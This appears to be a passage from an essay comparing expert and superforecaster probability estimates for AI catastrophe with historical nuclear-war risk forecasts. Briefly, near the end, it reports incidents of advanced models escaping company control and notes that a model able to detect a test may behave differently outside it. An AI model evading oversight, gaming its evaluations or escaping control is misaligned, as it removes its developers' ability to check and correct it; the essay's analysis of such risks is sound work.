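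Even people who took such care were sometimes inconsistent. Participants had to say how their estimate would change if some event happened and how it would change if it did not. If one of those answers is higher than the original estimate, the other must be lower. A third of the participants broke this rule or contradicted their own written reasons at least once, although the researchers had to discard fewer than 5% of the forecasts.

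Half of the specialists in the 2005 Lugar survey put the chance of a nuclear attack within ten years at 20% or more, and no attack occurred. In *Russia-Ukraine Conflict*, skilled forecasters gave about a 7% chance that Russia would test a nuclear weapon, and Russia did not test one in 2022. Neither result is much evidence for or against the forecasts, because both groups thought the event would probably not happen.

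Waiting until 2045 will not settle the newer disagreement either. If no catastrophe happens, that outcome will have been only 1.04 times as likely under a 1% forecast as under a 5% forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore asked participants to predict what the median specialist would say, a method that has sometimes worked as well as scoring people against real events. Its weakness here is that participants score as well for predicting the specialists' mistakes as for predicting their insights.

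The Belfer Center's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war* summarises a later article on the survey that gives the same medians. The survey also included questions about smaller events, some due to be settled in 2026 and many more in 2030. For example, the median specialist put the chance that China would invade Taiwan before 2030 at 25%, and the median superforecaster at 19%.

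## Comparison with estimates of AI catastrophe

The Forecasting Research Institute has also asked specialists and superforecasters about artificial intelligence. Some people who build AI systems think future ones could kill much or all of humanity, by escaping human control or by helping someone make weapons. Others think this very unlikely. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which AI experts and public figures signed, called for making it "a global priority" to reduce the danger, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories were comparing how much attention these dangers deserve, not how likely they are or how well anyone can estimate them.

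The probability of an AI catastrophe, like that of nuclear war, depends on questions from several fields. Engineers know most about how capable the systems may become and whether anyone can control them. But the probability also depends on whether companies would notice a dangerous system and hold it back, and whether governments would make them do so. There has been no AI catastrophe to study, whereas analysts of nuclear war could at least study the bombing of Japan.

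### The current numbers

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that studies how to make AI systems behave as people intend, publicly supported Coxon and put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at more than 10%. Spread evenly, 10% in ten years is about 1% a year. That matches RAND's consensus on nuclear war in the early 1960s, though human extinction would be much worse.

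*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists higher estimates from other insiders: about 50% from Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 70% within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI. Irving gave no time period, so his estimate can't be converted to an annual probability. Williams's works out to 33% a year, but it is conditional on no regulation or coordinated slowdown, so if governments do intervene, it will be as hard to score as Snow's forecast.

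Surveys cover more people, but they have asked about different events.

| Who answered | When | Event | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,778 AI researchers | October 2023 | Human extinction or something similarly bad | Median 5% on most wordings, 10% on one |
| 272 experts on AI | Late 2025 | More than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses from a given risk within five years | Above 10% for 18 of 24 risks |
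| Experts on a standing panel | May–June 2026 | AI kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 | Median 2% if AI progresses slowly, 10% if rapidly |

The first row comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a survey by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues of people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. Between 38% and 51% of them, depending on the wording, gave outcomes as bad as extinction at least a 10% chance. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, notes in its *FAQ* that it asked about such outcomes in four ways and got similar answers, which is good evidence that the median was not a result of how the question was phrased.

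The survey is weaker evidence of what the whole field thought, because only about 14% of the roughly 20,000 researchers invited replied. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the field's main American society, refused to take part. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of the questions took the viewpoint of people who already feared extinction. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported on a newer survey, in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. That result does not show how likely they thought catastrophe was, since someone could favour either step whether they put the risk at 1% or 50%.

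The second row comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which used the Delphi method, in which experts revise their answers over several rounds after seeing the group's. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be about 85%. The third row's panel gave much lower probabilities, even for smaller events. Its median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion in damage, with only about a quarter of that chance falling before 2031. The two results are compatible only if the 18 risks overlap heavily or the groups were counting different things. The Delphi experts' list included inequality and unemployment, which could easily cost $100 billion without causing anything most people would call an event.

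The Forecasting Research Institute set up the panel as a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the panel's answers for two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

| AI kills more than 10% of humanity | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
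|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Rapid progress makes the estimated risk five times as high over the longer periods and more than twelve times as high by 2030. Forecasters explained that it would give governments and society less time to adapt. The technical and political parts of the question are therefore linked, as false alarms and crises were. The experts also gave a 50% chance that American, British or European authorities would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030, which might lower the risk they were estimating.

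The wording of a question can affect an estimate as much as the choice of people to ask. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025) reports that the institute once asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100 and got a median of 5% when people answered in percentages. When they answered as "one in so many", the median was about one in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. This gap was between numerical answers, whereas Kent's colleagues had disagreed about a phrase. A discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* records that critics also found a fault in the panel's first report. Forecasters had predicted what share of the panel would later say that a given scenario had come true, but the institute presented their answers as the scenario's probability. It corrected the report.

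### Matching the claimants

Researchers in machine learning, the branch of computing behind modern AI, resemble the physicists of 1945. Both groups built a new technology, some of their members warned the public about it, and outsiders found it hard to check their claims. But the physicists could explain how a bomb worked and calculate roughly what it would destroy. Machine-learning researchers train a system on large amounts of data and then have to experiment to find out what it can do. They have no theory that predicts how a more capable system will behave. The physicists also agreed that the bomb was dangerous and argued about what governments would do with it, whereas AI researchers disagree about whether the systems themselves would be dangerous.

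Company staff are the closest match for the officers and officials. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) argues that ignoring them would be reckless, since they have seen models that the public has not. The argument from access is limited here too, because Hubinger's 10% covers the next ten years and so depends largely on judging systems that do not yet exist. Access to an unreleased model helps only somewhat with that. Kennedy's advisers similarly had the best intelligence available but had to guess what Khrushchev would do next.

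Staff have interests too, though it is less clear how these affect what they say. The Air Force wanted bombers, and its officers tended to argue that bombers made the country safer. AI staff who warn of extinction are criticising their own product, which would normally make them more believable. Critics counter, Axios reports, that talk of enormous power raises a company's valuation and invites regulation that would protect the companies already in the lead. That might explain a company's official statement, but it explains a resignation less well.

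The two cases also differ in who makes the decisions. A SAC officer worked for a government that controlled the weapons, and he could have gone to prison for publishing what he knew. The most advanced AI systems belong to competing companies, and a researcher can resign and reach millions of people the same day. Government officials know less about these systems than their predecessors knew about the bombers. In *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, the Institute for Security and Technology's survey of national security practitioners, 61% put the probability of an AI catastrophe at or above the threshold they would set for continuing to push for American leadership in AI. Their answers combined an estimate of the danger with a judgement about how much danger was acceptable, and Dahl had argued that specialists have no special authority to make that judgement.

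Forecasters now claim to have a general method, as the strategists did. But the strategists rarely gave probabilities and kept no record of their accuracy, while skilled forecasters give almost only probabilities and have long track records on subjects other than AI catastrophe. The strategists also examined bases, missiles and procedures in detail and found faults that somebody could fix, which forecasters usually don't do.

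Scholars of AI governance, who study how companies and states might control the technology, correspond to the Cold War political scientists, but they have far fewer past events to count. Richardson had 299 wars, and his successors could at least argue about which of them resembled a war between superpowers.

### One tournament on both dangers

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, allows a direct comparison. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes two kinds of participant, superforecasters and specialists in the risks being forecast. The 169 participants gave probabilities, debated them in teams, and could win money for accuracy and for persuading others. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The table gives the median estimates for the period up to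 2100.

| Event | Specialists | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear catastrophe | 8% | 4% | 2 |
| AI catastrophe | 12% | 2.1% | 6 |
| Extinction by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7 |
| Extinction by AI | 3% | 0.38% | 8 |

Specialists gave higher estimates than superforecasters for every risk in the table. On catastrophe, the two groups disagreed much more about AI than about nuclear war, as one would expect if nuclear history gave them some shared evidence. On extinction, they disagreed about as much over AI as over nuclear war. Nuclear history offers little evidence about extinction, because no past crisis shows whether anyone would survive a full-scale war.

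Superforecasters thought nuclear war was more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe, while specialists' estimates were higher for AI. But the nuclear estimate came from nuclear specialists and the AI estimate from AI specialists. Each group may have exaggerated the danger of its own subject, or people may have chosen their subject because they already thought it dangerous.

Months of debate hardly narrowed the gaps, and the Forecasting Research Institute reported that "few minds were changed", even among the most active participants. The institute then brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. The two groups looked for events before 2030 that would bring their estimates closer together, but one of the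 best they found would be expected to close the gap by only about one percentage point. They had read each other's arguments, so missing information did not explain their disagreement, whereas it partly explained the disagreement between Kennedy's advisers and the strategists who lacked clearances.

By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and specialists had done about equally well overall. Both had underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. In July 2025, for example, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. Specialists had put the chance of this happening by then at 8.6%, and superforecasters had put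 it at 2.3%.

That result favours the specialists by nearly four to one, but only as judges of how fast AI would improve. The chance of catastrophe also depends on what people and companies do with better systems, which the scores don't measure. People with more accurate short-term forecasts did not hold noticeably different views on the long-term risk. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* illustrates the same difficulty with another group of forecasters. Their median forecasts for tests of AI research skill in 2025 were mostly right, and three-quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to something as bad as extinction. Their accuracy is a reason to listen to them about the speed of progress, but a much weaker reason to adopt their view of its consequences.

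### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

In 2024, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor revived much of Rapoport's argument in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They accept that people can give probabilities for unique events, but object to governments acting on estimates of existential risk from AI. They consider three ways a forecaster might justify a probability to a sceptic.

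- From past cases. An insurer can look at similar drivers. For AI, people have proposed the extinction of animals, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, none of which shows how likely anyone is to build a superhuman system or lose control of it.
- From theory. Astronomers have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts, can work out from them how often large ones happen, and can use physics to estimate how large an impact would be catastrophic. Nobody has an equivalent model of technical progress and government.
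- From a record of good forecasts. Skill at predicting elections would not make anyone believe the same forecaster about aliens landing, and extinction by AI is no closer to the events on which forecasters earned their records.

Narayanan and Kapoor add that a record could not expose a forecaster who exaggerates rare dangers. They compare a forecaster who gives the true probability of every event with one who also knows it but never answers below 1%. If the two answer separate sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%, then by their calculation it would take about a hundred million questions to show that the first is better under logarithmic scoring, and about a trillion under Brier scoring.

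This overstates the difficulty. If both people answered the same questions, their scores would differ only on the rare events, and something like 100,000 questions would do. An evaluator who asked only about rare events would need far fewer. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events that really have one chance in a million. Almost certainly none of them will happen, but if 1% were right, the chance of that would be only

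0.99^300 ≈ 5%

A few hundred well-chosen questions could expose a large exaggeration. The aliens example is harder to answer, because someone who did well on 300 questions about other kinds of rare events might still be wrong about AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor also give reasons to expect the estimates to be too high. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Logarithmic scoring gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says zero and is wrong, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to answer towards the top of the range. Tetlock and colleagues considered this harsh penalty an advantage, but whether it is depends on whether one worries more about underestimating the risk or overestimating it.

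They wrote that any government relying on the tournament's numbers should use the superforecasters', because specialists generally forecast less well. The later scoring showed no such difference overall, and the specialists were less wrong about AI.

They advised rejecting restrictions on AI development, which they called unnecessary and likely to increase the risk, and adopting measures that would help even if the risk were negligible. A reader replied beneath the essay that uncertainty also counts against this advice. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how anyone can know that restrictions would increase it, and governments should also want measures that work if the risk is high. This seems right. Some measures may be like the hotline, worth having at any plausible risk, but others are more like the airborne bomber patrols, which no government could judge without at least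 an unstated estimate of the risk.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer part of this by putting the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit other people's freedom, because a democratic government owes an explanation to those who will bear the consequences. This political principle doesn't depend on how good the forecasts are. But someone who thinks the companies are exposing everyone else to danger could use it to demand an explanation from them.

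### Operating history and testing

After hundreds of test explosions, physicists could predict what a given nuclear bomb would do to a city, and the dispute was about whether anyone would use it. The form an AI catastrophe would take is itself uncertain. When asked about a smaller disaster, the institute's panel most often expected errors in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks, followed by military systems, but no list of routes to an AI catastrophe is as settled as the seven classes of nuclear war.

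The armed forces also kept the same kinds of weapon for years, so they accumulated a record of accidents and false alarms. AI companies replace their models within months, and estimates can go out of date almost as quickly. The institute's panel finished answering on 10 June 2026, two days before the American government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. The national security survey closed before a series of incidents in which companies lost control of advanced models, and its lead author, Mariami Tkeshelashvili, was sure that these incidents would have influenced the results. A new model makes evidence from older models less reliable, much as the harmless crashes of earlier bombs stopped being a good guide once sealed-pit bombs replaced them.

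A company can put an AI model through the same simulated emergency thousands of times before releasing it, whereas nobody could rerun the Cuban Missile Crisis to see how often it ended in war. If the model does nothing harmful in 10,000 independent trials, the 95% upper bound on the chance of harm per trial is about 0.03%. That is a much tighter limit than any historian could put on the chance that a nuclear crisis would end in war.

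Such a limit may still be too loose. If people used the model a million times a day in similar situations, the limit would allow up to 300 harmful acts a day. It also applies only to that model and to situations like those in the trials, and a model that can detect a test may behave differently outside it.

Tests are most useful for questions about equipment, as they were for Sandia's engineers. They can show whether a model will try to get round a safeguard, but not whether a company racing its competitors will delay a release because of the result. To find that out, researchers have to study what companies do when something goes wrong. In August 2026 the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* carried the headline "Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic". Researchers now have real incidents to examine, and they will have to judge how close each one came to disaster. Specialists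 still disagree about how close the Petrov incident and Able Archer came.
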